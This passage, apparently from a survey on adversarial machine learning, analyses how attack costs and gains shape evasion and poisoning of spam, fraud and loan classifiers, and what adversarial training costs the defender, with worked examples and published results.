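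The shape of $c$ also affects how the attacker distributes changes across features. Suppose a spammer has to lower a filter's score by 10 and can change two features, which lower it by 2 and 1 per unit. If each unit costs 1, the spammer should change only the more effective feature, by 5 units, at a cost of 5. If the cost is the squared distance, the spammer should change the features by 4 and 2 units, at a cost of $16+4=20$, because changing only the more effective one would cost 25. Training therefore prepares the learner for concentrated changes if the cost is linear and for diffuse ones if it is squared.

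Researchers seldom choose between these cost functions by studying attackers. Security papers have mostly used the sum of absolute changes or the Euclidean distance, while papers on images use the Euclidean distance or the largest change to any pixel. Vorobeychik attributes the difference mainly to research conventions and calls the cost functions "highly stylized". For example, they do not account for whether malware still works after the attacker changes it.

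Squared distance is also mathematically convenient. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* explains that if the attacker's loss is convex, adding a squared cost leaves only one best attack, which makes the learner's problem much easier to solve. The paper drops this cost and has the learner assume that an attacker with several equally good attacks will choose the most harmful. Its filters predicted later spam and fake reviews more accurately than the older model with the squared cost. This is only weak evidence against the squared cost, because the new model also represents messages and solves the game differently.

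### How far a paying attacker will go

Suppose that a successful attack is worth $g$ and that altering an input by distance $d$ costs $kd^2$. If the nearest version that fools the model is at distance $d$, the attacker's profit is $g-kd^2$. The attack pays only if

$$d<\sqrt{g/k}$$

This limit, the attacker's reach, is 5 when $g=100$ and $k=4$. Altering a message 3 units from the boundary yields a profit of 64, while altering one 6 units away loses 44. If the gain doubles to 200, the reach grows to about 7.1, and altering the message 6 units away yields a profit of 56.

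The reach depends only on the ratio of gain to cost, so doubling the gain has the same effect as halving $k$. A learner has to quadruple $k$ to halve the reach. These figures assume that the cost rises with the square of the distance. If the cost were $4d$, the reach would be 25, and doubling the gain would double it to 50. A learner who expects attacks to become more valuable therefore needs to know how quickly the cost rises with distance, as well as the cost of a typical alteration.

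If success is uncertain, the expected gain replaces $g$. With the general payoffs, the reach is $\sqrt{(pG-(1-p)F)/k}$, as long as $pG > (1-p)F$. A 50% chance of earning 100, with no penalty for failure, gives a reach of about 3.5.

Fixed costs don't change the reach, but they affect how many messages an attacker must send to break even. With $g=100$, $k=4$ and a fixed cost of 6,400, an attacker whose messages lie 3 units from the boundary breaks even after 100 successes. If the learner moves the boundary so that the distance becomes 4.9, each success earns only 3.96 and the attacker needs more than 1,600 successes. The defence can therefore make a small campaign unprofitable before the required alterations exceed the reach.

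### Attacks with partial success

The sharp limit comes from the all-or-nothing gain. Tong, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners*, study a model that predicts a number, so an attack can partly succeed. The attacker wants the prediction to be close to a target $z$, such as a low risk score on a loan application. When $n$ learners use linear models with weights $\theta_i$, the attacker chooses one altered input $x'$ for all of them to minimise

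$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\theta_i^{\top}x'-z)^2+\lambda\,\lVert x'-x\rVert^2$$

With a single learner, their solution reduces to

$$x'=x+\frac{z-\theta^{\top}x}{\lambda+\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\,\theta$$

The attack moves the prediction a share $\lVert\theta\rVert^2/(\lambda+\lVert\theta\rVert^2)$ of the way to the target. If $\lVert\theta\rVert^2=4$, the share is 80% when $\lambda=1$, 50% when $\lambda=4$, and 10% when $\lambda=36$. No finite value of $\lambda$ stops the attack completely, because a very small alteration costs almost nothing. The learner can limit the damage by using smaller weights, but this also makes the model less responsive to unaltered inputs.

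Tong and colleagues assume that the attacker uses one attack against many learners, because criminals often send the same spam or malware to many organisations. This spreads the cost of the alteration across the learners. If five learners use the same weights and $\lambda=4$, the attack moves their predictions 83% of the way to the attacker's target, compared with 50% for a single learner, as if $\lambda$ were a fifth as large. A learner that estimates the attacker's costs from its own losses alone would therefore underestimate the attack.

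### When a budget and a penalty give the same attack

With all-or-nothing gains, a budget can replace a penalty. An attacker with $g=100$ and $k=4$ can profitably fool the model on inputs less than 5 units from the boundary, and an attacker with a budget of 5 can fool it on the same inputs, apart from ties at exactly 5. A learner who only counts errors therefore faces the same problem in both cases. This holds only if $g$ and $k$ are the same for every input. If some messages are worth 400 to the attacker, the distance for those messages rises to 10, and no single budget is equivalent to the penalty for all messages.

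Even when both attackers cause the same errors, they may alter the inputs differently, because only the attacker with an attack cost has a reason to stop just past the decision boundary. The learner would then train on different adversarial examples depending on which attacker it faced.

A budget and a penalty also differ when the attacker's gain is smooth. Suppose that the loss on one input rises by 2 for each unit of alteration and the loss on another rises by 10. With a budget of 1, the attacker moves both inputs by 1 unit. With a cost of $\gamma d^2$ for moving an input a distance $d$, the attacker moves each input until the marginal cost equals the slope $s$ of the loss, at $d=s/(2\gamma)$. If $\gamma=1$, the inputs move by 1 and 5 units, and keeping the second input to 1 unit would require a $\gamma$ five times as high. Under a penalty, the attacker therefore makes the largest changes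 to the inputs where the model is most sensitive, and makes smaller changes if the learner reduces that sensitivity.

A single penalty coefficient for all inputs matches a pooled budget, which the attacker can divide freely among inputs. In this example, the average squared distance is $(1+25)/2=13$. An attacker whose pooled budget limits that average to 13 would also choose distances of 1 and 5, which raise the loss by 26 on average. If each input had its own limit of 13 on the squared distance, both would move by about 3.6 and the average increase would be only 21.6.

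Prices and pooled budgets can still lead to different attacks when gains are all-or-nothing. Suppose that two inputs are each 3 units from the boundary and worth 100. The attacker alters both if the price $k$ is below about 11.1 and neither if it is above. A pooled budget that covers only one alteration produces exactly one error. A price can do this only at the threshold, where the attacker is indifferent.

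### Training against a price on distance

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, turned this link between prices and pooled budgets into a training method. Their attacker can change the whole distribution of the data and pays a price $\gamma$ for each unit of transport cost, the lowest average cost of moving the original data to their new positions. The learner minimises

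$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)\big],\qquad \phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_z\big\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}$$

where $z_0$ is an original example, $z$ is its altered version and $\ell$ is the loss. The cost $c$ is usually the squared distance, with an infinite cost for changing the correct label. An infinite cost can also rule out changes outside a small region of an image, so the same formula can combine prices with hard limits.

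For any pooled budget $\rho$, Sinha and colleagues show that

$$\sup_{\text{transport cost}\,\le\,\rho}\mathbb{E}[\ell]\;=\;\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}[\phi_\gamma]\big\}$$

Any price therefore gives an upper bound on the loss under any pooled budget. In the example with slopes of 2 and 10, the average of $\phi_1$ is 13 if the loss starts at zero. For a budget of 13, the bound is $13+13=26$, which is exact. For a budget of 4, the bound is 17, while the true worst-case loss is about 14.4. The bound is tightest when the budget equals the amount that the paying attacker would spend. It also holds when each input has its own budget of $\rho$, because a pooled budget allows every attack that the separate budgets allow.

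The main advantage of the price is that it can make the best attack easier to find. If the slope of the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the cost is the squared distance, the attacker's profit has a single peak whenever $\gamma>L/2$, because the marginal cost then rises faster than the marginal gain can. Gradient ascent can therefore find the best attack. Standard adversarial training has no such guarantee and may miss the worst alteration.

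Sinha and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, setting the budgets of the competing methods to match the average distance their own attacker moved the images. All the methods had at least 99% clean accuracy. Theirs matched or beat the others against imperceptible attacks but did worse against attacks with large budgets. The guarantee covers only attackers who face a high penalty for moving an image far, and they are the least threatening to a learner.

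*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection, arguing that a penalty high enough to guarantee a single peak keeps the altered inputs so close to the originals that training approaches ordinary training without an attacker. Modelling realistic attackers requires a much lower penalty, and the learner then has to solve a problem with many peaks.

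Searching uphill from each input separately can then waste the attacker's resources. In one of their examples, the search moves two points to two destinations, with a total squared distance of 36.6. Swapping the destinations would produce the same altered data with a total of 28.0. They propose one method that lets inputs in a batch take over each other's destinations, and another that restricts the attacker to alterations that avoid this waste.

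Their tests on CIFAR-10 used a hard budget on the distance, measured in pixel values. Under a standard suite of attacks, training with a penalty on distance and the ordinary search gave a robust accuracy of 48.9%, and training with a hard budget gave 50.3%. Clean accuracy was about 90% for both. The two new methods, which also used a penalty, reached robust accuracies of 54.5% and 57.7%. In these experiments, robust accuracy depended more on how well the learner solved the attacker's problem than on whether training used a penalty or a budget. The test favoured training with a hard budget, and nobody estimated what distance would cost a real attacker.

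### When costs leave the equilibrium unchanged

Costs make the players' payoffs sum to something other than zero, but this does not always change how they should play. Dritsoula and colleagues use this fact to analyse their detection game, and the general argument is short. It requires three conditions:

- The players move at the same time.
- The attacker's gain equals the learner's loss $L(f,a)$, where $f$ is the learner's model and $a$ is the attack.
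- Each player's cost depends only on that player's own action.

The payoffs are then

$$U_A=L(f,a)-C_A(a),\qquad U_L=-L(f,a)-C_L(f)$$

Now add the opponent's cost to each payoff:

$$\tilde U_A=L(f,a)-C_A(a)+C_L(f),\qquad \tilde U_L=-L(f,a)-C_L(f)+C_A(a)$$

These payoffs sum to zero. The attacker cannot influence $C_L(f)$, so for any given model this term adds the same amount to the payoff of every attack and leaves the attacker's ranking of attacks unchanged. The learner likewise cannot influence the term added to its own payoff, so its ranking of models stays the same. If a player randomises, the added term is an average that the opponent still cannot influence. Both games therefore have the same best responses and Nash equilibria.

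This lets a learner use established methods for zero-sum games even when both sides have costs. The costs still affect the equilibrium, because each player's cost remains in the game. Actual payoffs can also differ between equilibria. The zero-sum game has a single value $v$, but the attacker receives $v-C_L(f)$ on average, which is lower in an equilibrium where the learner has a higher cost.

An invented example shows the result and one way it can fail. The learner can use a word filter or a link filter, both free. The spammer can use a light disguise that costs 1 or a heavy one that costs 6.

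| Filter | Learner's loss, light disguise | Learner's loss, heavy disguise | Spammer's profit, light disguise | Spammer's profit, heavy disguise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Word filter | 6 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Link filter | 2 | 10 | 1 | 4 |

If the learner and the spammer move at the same time, then in equilibrium the learner uses the word filter with probability 3/8 and the spammer uses each disguise half the time. On average, the learner loses 6 and the spammer earns 2.5. The equilibrium probabilities are the same in the zero-sum version, where the learner loses exactly the spammer's profit.

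Now suppose the learner commits first. The spammer answers the word filter with the light disguise and the link filter with the heavy one. The learner loses 6 with the word filter and 10 with the link filter, so it should choose the word filter. In the zero-sum version, the learner instead chooses the link filter, because the spammer's profit is 4 with that filter and 5 with the word filter. The learner then counts the 6 that the spammer spends on the heavy disguise as a benefit, although it receives none of this money. The proof fails because the learner's choice now influences the attack, so $C_A(a)$ is no longer a constant.

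The learner could lose even less by announcing a random mixture. If it uses the word filter 40% of the time, the light disguise earns the spammer 2.6 and the heavy one 2.4, so the spammer chooses the light one and the learner loses 3.6 on average. In a zero-sum game, announcing a mixture would give the learner no advantage over moving at the same time.

The objective of Sinha and colleagues also subtracts the attacker's cost from the learner's loss, which is correct for their purpose of bounding losses under a budget. But a learner who interprets $\gamma$ as a real attacker's cost, and releases the model first, should minimise the loss after the attacker's best reply, without subtracting the attacker's cost.

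The second condition can hold even when the players measure their payoffs in different units and the gain differs from the loss by an amount that only one of them controls. Dalvi and colleagues' payoffs meet it because the spammer's gain from each delivered message is ten times the learner's loss, and the spammer cannot affect the losses from blocked legitimate mail. If the spammer and learner moved at the same time, their game would have the same equilibria as a zero-sum game.

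The condition fails when the difference depends on both players. In Brückner and colleagues' game, each player's cost depends only on its own action, but the sum of the two losses on a spam message varies with the message's score. Both players influence the score, so adding the opponent's cost does not make the game zero-sum. In Tong and colleagues' game, the attacker wants a prediction near $z$ while the learners want one near the truth, and the learners commit first. The third condition can fail too. With the dictionary list, Lowd and Meek's spammer needed more than twice as many queries against naive Bayes as against maximum entropy, so the attack cost depended on the learner's choice of filter.

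Brückner and colleagues consider simultaneous moves suitable when the learner keeps adding observed attacks to its training data and updating the model, and they recommend the sequential game when attackers can study the model first. Spam filtering lies between these two cases, because email providers don't publish full details of their filters but spammers can probe them.

### Paying to poison training data

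Vorobeychik writes the objective of an attacker who poisons training data as $U(\theta(D'))-c(D,D')$, where $D$ is the original training set, $D'$ the poisoned one, $\theta(D')$ the resulting model, $U$ its value to the attacker and $c$ the cost of the changes. In *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (2023), the attacker alters recorded rewards so that the players who learn from them adopt a chosen set of strategies, and minimises the sum of the absolute changes. In *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator*, Liu, Wang and Gao (2024) limit how far the attacker may alter each training image and assign no cost to changes within that limit. Neither game has a separate cost for each planted example, but Vorobeychik's formula can include one. If $m$ planted examples cost $\kappa$ each, then $c=\kappa m$, and the attack is worthwhile if the gain exceeds $\kappa m$ for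 some $m$. Nelson and colleagues' attacker needed 101 messages to make a filter useless to most users. If that were worth $50 to the attacker, the attack would be profitable at any price below about 50 cents per message. A learner could deter it by making each planted message more expensive or by increasing the number that the attack requires.

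## Training against an attacker who compares gain with cost

In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) measured both the attacker's gain and the attack cost mainly in dollars and built a comparison of the two into adversarial training. They worked with tabular data, meaning records with separate fields, such as a payment's amount, the card type and the buyer's email domain. Banks use models of such data to detect fraud and assess loan applicants.

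They object to the usual attack budgets because distance means little for such records. No one can measure the distance between an Android phone and an iPhone, but switching phones costs a fraudster money. A uniform budget also doesn't reflect that a fraudster gains far more from a $2,000 payment than from a $200 one.

### Two kinds of attacker

The cost-bounded attacker has the same budget $\varepsilon$ for every record and makes any alteration $x'$ that fools the model and satisfies

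$$c(x,x')\le\varepsilon$$

where $x$ is the original record and $c$ is the cost of the changes in dollars. This attacker might spend $30 to disguise a payment worth $10.

The utility-bounded attacker also looks at the gain $g$ and attacks only if the profit reaches a margin $\tau$:

$$g(x')-c(x,x')\ge\tau$$

If the changes don't affect the gain, this is the same as

$$c(x,x')\le g(x)-\tau$$

Each record therefore has its own budget, equal to its gain minus the margin. Setting the margin to zero gives the reach formula for squared distances. An earlier paper, *Strategic Classification* (2015), also limits each person's cost to their gain from a better verdict, but uses the same gain for everyone.

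Both attackers can query the model and discard any alteration that fails. Every attack they send therefore has $p=1$ in the general payoffs, so the penalty for failure never applies. Queries do not count toward the attack cost.

### The two training objectives

The learner's problem for each attacker is

$$\text{Uniform budget:}\quad \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{c(x,x')\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

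$$\text{Gain-based budget:}\quad \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{c(x,x')\le[g(x)-\tau]_+}L(\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

The symbol $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero, so a record worth less than the margin enters training unaltered. Lowering the margin strengthens the defence, because the learner then prepares for attackers who accept smaller profits. The gain affects only the budget, so an error on a $2,000 payment adds no more to the learner's loss than the same error on a $200 payment.

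Suppose a fraudster wants to make two payments, one of $200 and one of $2,000. The cheapest successful disguise costs $150 for either payment, and the fraudster wants a profit of at least $100.

| | $200 payment | $2,000 payment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Profit with the disguise | $50 | $1,850 |
| Worth attacking with a $100 margin? | No | Yes |
| Low uniform budget | $100 | $100 |
| High uniform budget | $1,900 | $1,900 |
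| Gain-based budget with a $100 margin | $100 | $1,900 |

With the low uniform budget, training never includes the $150 disguise, so the model remains vulnerable to the attack that earns $1,850. The high uniform budget covers this attack but also prepares the model for someone who would spend $1,900 to steal $200. This unnecessary robustness is likely to reduce clean accuracy. The gain-based budget includes the disguise only for the larger payment.

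### Making the training affordable

To find attacks on real records, Kireev and colleagues treat every possible version of a record as a point in a graph, with links between versions that differ in one field. Their search starts from the original record and repeatedly makes the change that moves the model's score furthest towards the wrong class per dollar spent. Against TabNet, a neural network designed for tabular data, the resulting attacks cost on average only 3% more than the cheapest successful ones.

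This search calls the model thousands of times for each record, which Kireev and colleagues estimate takes 1 to 10 seconds per record. At that speed, attacking each of 600,000 payments once, in sequence, would take 7 to 69 days. Their training on card payments took 400 passes through the data, each with new attacks.

They therefore replace the search with projected gradient descent, the method that standard adversarial training uses, with 20 steps per record. Gradients require fields that vary continuously, so the learner relaxes the attacker's constraints in two steps:

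1. It represents each category by a separate number. With two card types, Visa becomes (1, 0) and Mastercard becomes (0, 1), and the attacker may also choose values in between. If changing the card costs $20, moving halfway to (0.5, 0.5) costs $10.
2. It enlarges the set of affordable alterations to a convex one, so that it can easily move any alteration that exceeds the budget back to the nearest affordable point.

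The relaxed cost never exceeds the real cost, so the enlarged set contains every alteration a real attacker could afford. But it also contains records that cannot exist, such as a card that is half Visa and half Mastercard. Every change within a category field is priced as the cheapest one. The paper's definition even allows the attacker to go beyond a complete change. With a budget of $1,900 and a $20 card, the attacker can move the numbers for the card type 95 times as far as a real change would.

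The learner thus trains against an attacker with too many options, which can reduce clean accuracy unnecessarily. As in standard adversarial training, the search may miss this attacker's best move. The method also works only for models with usable gradients, which excludes XGBoost, a popular model that combines many decision trees. Without a defence, XGBoost had the highest accuracy on the card payments, at 83%, compared with 77% for TabNet and 62% for logistic regression.

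### Data, accuracy and profits

Kireev and colleagues used three collections:

- **IEEE-CIS** has about 600,000 card payments, some of them fraudulent. The gain is the amount of the payment. The attacker can change the type of device for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the type of card for $20.
- **HomeCredit** has 300,000 applicants for home loans. The gain is the amount of the loan, and the attacker can change 28 of the 33 fields. Costs range from $0.10 for the hour of the application to $1,000 for a fake degree, and improving a credit score costs more.
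- **TwitterBot** has more than 3,400 Twitter accounts, some run by bots. The gain is the number of followers, which is not in dollars like the costs, so the difference between them has no clear meaning.

Each defence was compared with a simple model that uses none of the fields the attacker can change. That model is immune to these attacks, so adversarial training is useful only if it produces a model with higher accuracy on clean data.

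| Data | Clean accuracy without a defence | Clean accuracy with changeable fields removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| IEEE-CIS | 75.5% | 68.5% |
| HomeCredit | 68.0% | 55.6% |
| TwitterBot | 77.5% | 77.3% |

On TwitterBot, removing the fields has almost no downside, so the tests of adversarial training covered only IEEE-CIS and HomeCredit. The undefended models were easy to attack. On IEEE-CIS, cost-bounded attacks earned an average profit of about $10 to $125 per success, depending on the model. The average was highest for TabNet, where nearly every attack succeeded. On HomeCredit, the average was between $400,000 and $600,000, but this counts the whole loan as gain, as if the borrower repaid none of it.

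The defended TabNet models had the following clean accuracies, compared with 77% on IEEE-CIS and 68% on HomeCredit for the undefended versions:

| Data | Training | Clean accuracy, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | Uniform budget of $1, $3, $10, $30 | 73%, 72%, 69%, 66% |
| IEEE-CIS | Margin of $500, $200, $100, $50, $20, $10, $0 | 75%, 73%, 70%, 69%, 69%, 66%, 68% |
| HomeCredit | Uniform budget of $10, $100, $300, $1,000, $4,000 | 68%, 67%, 67%, 67%, 63% |
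| HomeCredit | Margin of $1 million, $800,000, $600,000, $400,000, $300,000 | 68%, 66%, 61%, 60%, 57% |

Both methods worked when the learner trained for the right kind of attacker. Cost-bounded attackers had substantial success only if they spent more than the learner had assumed. On IEEE-CIS, utility-bounded attackers succeeded only if they accepted a smaller profit than the margin used in training. The same was broadly true on HomeCredit, although models trained for margins below $500,000 did not stop every attacker who wanted more than the training margin.

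The strongest defences on IEEE-CIS, however, were not worth using. A uniform budget of $30 or a margin of $10 gave a clean accuracy of 66%, lower than the 68.5% from simply removing the three fields.

The costs on IEEE-CIS also leave little room for budgets to vary. Changing all three fields costs $20.30, so an attacker with no minimum profit can afford every change to either a $200 or a $2,000 payment. An attacker with a minimum profit of $100 has no budget for payments of up to $100, a partial budget for those between $100 and $120.30, and enough for every change to those of $120.30 or more. Gain-based training on this dataset therefore mainly affects which payments are protected, and the HomeCredit results are more informative about the effect of varying the budget.

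### When the learner models the wrong attacker

Kireev and colleagues also trained models against one kind of attacker and tested them against the other. Gain-based training improved robustness to cost-bounded attackers on both datasets, with larger improvements at lower margins. Training with a uniform budget helped against utility-bounded attackers on IEEE-CIS but did little on HomeCredit. For some settings, including the budget of $4,000, the utility-bounded attacker made a higher average profit than against the undefended model.

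This average covers only successful attacks, so it can rise while total profit falls. If attacks on loans of $100,000 and $500,000 both succeed at negligible cost, the average profit is $300,000 and the total is $600,000. Stopping only the smaller attack raises the average to $500,000 but reduces the total to $500,000. The HomeCredit result therefore shows that uniform training can fail to stop the most valuable attacks, but not that it increases an attacker's total profit.

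The sizes of the budgets probably explain much of the difference between the two methods. Training for one attacker also prepares the model for the other on any record where the first has at least as large a budget. Gain-based training therefore covers a cost-bounded attacker wherever

$$g(x)-\tau\ge\varepsilon$$

For a $700,000 loan and a $600,000 margin, the gain-based budget is $100,000, 25 times the uniform budget of $4,000. Uniform training may have failed because its budget was too small, and a fairer comparison would include uniform budgets of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

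Varying the budget still compares well on accuracy. Training with a margin of $800,000 kept clean accuracy at 66%, compared with 63% for the uniform budget of $4,000, because it left all loans of up to $800,000 unaltered. It also prepared the model for far more expensive attacks on the largest loans. At a margin of $1 million, the success rate of attacks fell by 40% with no loss of accuracy. Gain-based training was consistently more robust than uniform training at the same accuracy against utility-bounded attackers. Against cost-bounded attackers, it did better for the largest budgets but worse for small ones.

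Kireev and colleagues conclude that a learner who doesn't know the attacker's objective should use gain-based training, though this advice depends on the gain-based budgets being large enough. Ehrenberg and colleagues, whose attackers all had the same budget, hedged against a wrong guess about the motive by mixing in attacks with randomly chosen motives. Even when these made up 80% of the mixture, training with a correct guess worked better than standard adversarial training. When the guess was wrong, mixing reduced the damage, but standard training remained better against the worst possible attacker.

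### The assumptions about gains and costs

Gain-based training assumes that the attacker cannot change the gain, but a real fraudster can do so by changing a payment's amount. Kireev and colleagues tested gain-based training on IEEE-CIS against an attacker who could change the amount, with each added dollar costing a dollar. The trained model was still more robust than an undefended one, but a lower margin no longer reliably gave more protection, and some models trained for high margins were more robust than models trained for low ones. The test was fairly mild, because an attacker who pays a dollar to add a dollar makes no extra profit.

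They also assume that costs add up across fields. This is wrong if a criminal can buy a stolen identity that comes with a card, an email account and a phone number for a single price. The sum of the separate prices would then overstate the attack cost, and the learner would underestimate what the attacker can do. Costs do not have to be proportional to the size of a change, however. To improve a credit score, the attacker pays someone with a perfect score to share their credit, which closes half of the remaining gap to the maximum. If one such arrangement costs $10,000, moving from score $s$ to score $s'$ on a scale from 0 to 1 costs

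$$10{,}000\times\log_2\frac{1-s}{1-s'}$$

dollars. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs $10,000, and so does going from 0.9 to 0.95. Kireev and colleagues can include this in training by measuring the score on a logarithmic scale. They acknowledge that nobody outside the credit agencies knows how the scores really respond.

The researchers chose all the costs themselves, partly from prices on darknet markets and partly by assumption. They argue that these estimates need not be accurate, because the learner needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs. If the learner assumes that a card costs $15 and the real price is $20, it prepares for every attack that the real attacker can afford and some that the attacker can't. Against a utility-bounded attacker, the learner also needs an upper bound on the gain, because underestimating the gain makes the assumed attack budget too small.

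The reply is correct for a model that withstands every attack within the assumed budget, but adversarial training rarely produces such a model. Assuming lower attack costs can also reduce clean accuracy. As the assumed costs approach zero, the attacker can change every field freely, and the learner can do little better than ignore those fields. On HomeCredit, that would reduce clean accuracy from 68.0% to 55.6%.

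A lower bound on costs is not enough if honest people also alter their records. In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023), qualified applicants do so to get approved, and a learner who underestimates their costs may set a standard that is too costly for them to meet. According to the paper, a classifier that is perfect under the assumed costs may do no better than chance if the estimate is even slightly wrong. This is a worst-case result, though. The method in *Strategic Classification* still outperformed a support vector machine when its assumed cost function was wrong.

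### Later work on costs in tabular data

Adversarial training is the most common defence in research on attacks against tabular models. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) counted 18 studies that used it, but found that researchers had done little testing of attacks against such defences. Recent work supports the idea that costs matter and shows that they are difficult to specify.

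In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) object that the method of Kireev and colleagues requires someone to set a price for each field by hand and ignores relations between fields. Their attack measures cost automatically, by the number of fields changed and the largest change as a share of a field's range. This works for any dataset, but it counts a new device type and a new card equally, although Kireev and colleagues estimate that the card costs 200 times as much. The measured cost is also not in dollars, so a learner cannot subtract it from a gain.

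Attacks can look harder than they are when they ignore relations between fields. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked a model of loan defaults in which the monthly instalment has to match the loan's amount, interest rate and term. When the attack ignored this rule, it produced an average of 3.7 successful alterations per run that were valid records. When it recalculated the instalment after each step and changed only fields that a borrower could influence, the average rose to 2,832.3.

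Zeng and colleagues also tested adversarial training on the IEEE-CIS payments, with the same budget for every record. They scored models from 0 to 1 by how well they ranked the rare frauds above legitimate payments. Under attack, adversarial training raised this score from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.105 to 0.316 on the loans. These results support adversarial training for financial data, but the experiments did not test gain-based budgets, which Zeng and colleagues leave to future work.

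If a low-cost change fools the model, the costs of other changes can become almost irrelevant. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) assigns costs to 30 website features according to how long each takes to change. A change that takes up to a day's work, such as installing a free security certificate, costs one unit, while improving a site's traffic takes weeks and costs at least four. The four models tested were between 92.7% and 96.5% accurate, but the median cost of evading each was only two units. Three features accounted for about 80% or more of the changes in the lowest-cost attacks.

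These results give some support for using rough cost estimates. Varying every cost randomly by up to 20% left the median at 2. Doubling the costs of the slow changes also left it at 2, because attackers hardly used them, but doubling the costs of the quick changes raised it to 4. A learner therefore needs good estimates mainly for the lowest-cost changes that work.

Allagan and colleagues argue that no model can raise this minimum cost unless the features or their costs change. Their proof assumes that a given share of phishing sites can evade the model with a single change of the lowest cost. Adversarial training could reduce that share by making the model rely less on low-cost features, but none of the four models was trained this way.

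## What the learner pays for adversarial data and model updates

The learner has four costs: lost accuracy, producing adversarial examples, training on them, and changing a model that is already in use. Kireev and colleagues' strongest defences for card payments lowered clean accuracy so much that the learner would have done better to drop the changeable fields.

| Cost | What it covers | When it arises | Place in the learner's payoff |
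|---|---|---|---|
| Producing adversarial examples | Computing for simulated attacks, or gathering real ones | For the first model and at each update | $C_{\text{gen}}$ |
| Training on them | Computing to adjust the parameters | For the first model and at each update | $C_{\text{gen}}$ for the first model, $C_{\text{upd}}$ afterwards |
| Changing a model in use | Labels for new data, testing, staff time, disruption | At each update | $C_{\text{upd}}$ |
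| Lost clean accuracy | Additional errors on unaltered inputs | With every unaltered input | Lower $V$ |

Some games also charge the learner for how far an update moves the decision boundary. Over a period with $R$ updates and $n$ unaltered inputs, the total is

$$C_0+R\,C_1+n\,\Delta\,e$$

where $C_0$ is the additional cost of making the first model robust, $C_1$ is the full cost of one update, $\Delta$ is the drop in clean accuracy and $e$ is the harm from one error.

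Suppose an email provider spends an additional $10,000 on computing for its first model and $3,000 for each of four updates a year. Clean accuracy falls by one percentage point, and each error does 1 cent of harm. With 50 million legitimate messages a year, the lost accuracy costs $5,000, less than a fifth of the first-year total of $27,000. With 5 billion messages, it costs $500,000, far more than the $22,000 spent on computing. A provider should therefore look for cheaper training if it is small and care more about clean accuracy if it is large.

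### Counting the computing

Each attack step in standard adversarial training runs the model forward to compute the loss and backward to find how the loss depends on the input. With $k$ steps, a batch needs $k$ forward and $k$ backward passes for the attack, plus one of each to update the parameters. Ordinary training needs only the passes for the update, so adversarial training takes about $k+1$ times as much computation. With $k=10$, a training run that would otherwise cost $1,000 costs $11,000, of which $10,000 is generation cost.

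This count is somewhat too high, because an attack step uses only the gradient for the input and can skip the gradients for the parameters. By a common approximation for language models, a forward pass takes $2ND$ operations and a full backward pass takes $4ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) processed. Skipping the parameter gradients saves about half of the backward pass, so each attack step takes about $4ND$. Ten attack steps and the update then take $40ND + 6ND = 46ND$, about 7.7 times the computation of ordinary training.

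Measured times can be lower still. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) divides the time for one training pass through a set of handwritten digits into a fixed part and a part for each attack step. Its figures imply about 5.5 seconds plus 2.6 seconds per step. Ten steps would therefore take nearly six times as long as ordinary training. The forty steps normally used for these digits take about 110 seconds, twenty times as long as ordinary training. Adding processors can't fully remove the delay, because each step starts from the result of the previous one.

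### Cheaper adversarial examples

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises the best-known shortcuts, which date from 2019 and 2020. FreeAT uses the same backward pass to alter the input and update the model. YOPO uses an approximation based on the network's first layer to avoid running the attack through the whole network. FastAT takes a single attack step, which lowers the simple count from 11 to 2, but it suffers from catastrophic overfitting, in which the model becomes robust to the one-step attack and abruptly loses its robustness to stronger ones.

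Learners can adjust the settings and start again after such failures. *SORA* (2026) argues that many fast methods therefore hide large tuning costs. The generation cost should include the failed runs. If one run takes 2 units and the learner needs six runs to find settings that work, the total is 12 units, more than a single run with ten attack steps.

Recent methods nonetheless train quickly on small images. In *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), one method trained a model on CIFAR-10 in about 30 minutes and reached a robust accuracy of 48.6%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it took about the same time and reached 26.2%. More training time or memory did not always make models more robust. On a set of larger images, a method that adds a penalty to stabilise one-step training took almost 10 hours and reached only 17.9%. Another method used 21 gigabytes of memory on the same images without a matching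 gain in robustness.

The learner can also attack fewer inputs. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) alters only the most informative share $\rho$ of each batch, and its models were about as robust as fully adversarially trained ones on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. This reduces the computing for attacks in proportion to $\rho$, but the learner still trains on the whole batch. With ten steps and $\rho=0.3$, the simple count falls from 11 to $1+10\times0.3=4$. Kireev and colleagues' gain-based training could save computing similarly, because records worth less than the attacker's profit margin need no attack.

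Memory can limit adversarial training of large language models as much as computing time does. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) trains only about 0.01% to 0.02% as many parameters as the model has and searches for attacks on a reduced version of it. This took 30% fewer operations per training step on average and 57% to 74% less peak memory than a method that updates the full model. The resulting models were less robust, so a lower $V$ when attacks occur offsets part of the saving in $C_{\text{gen}}$.

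### Retraining until no new attack appears

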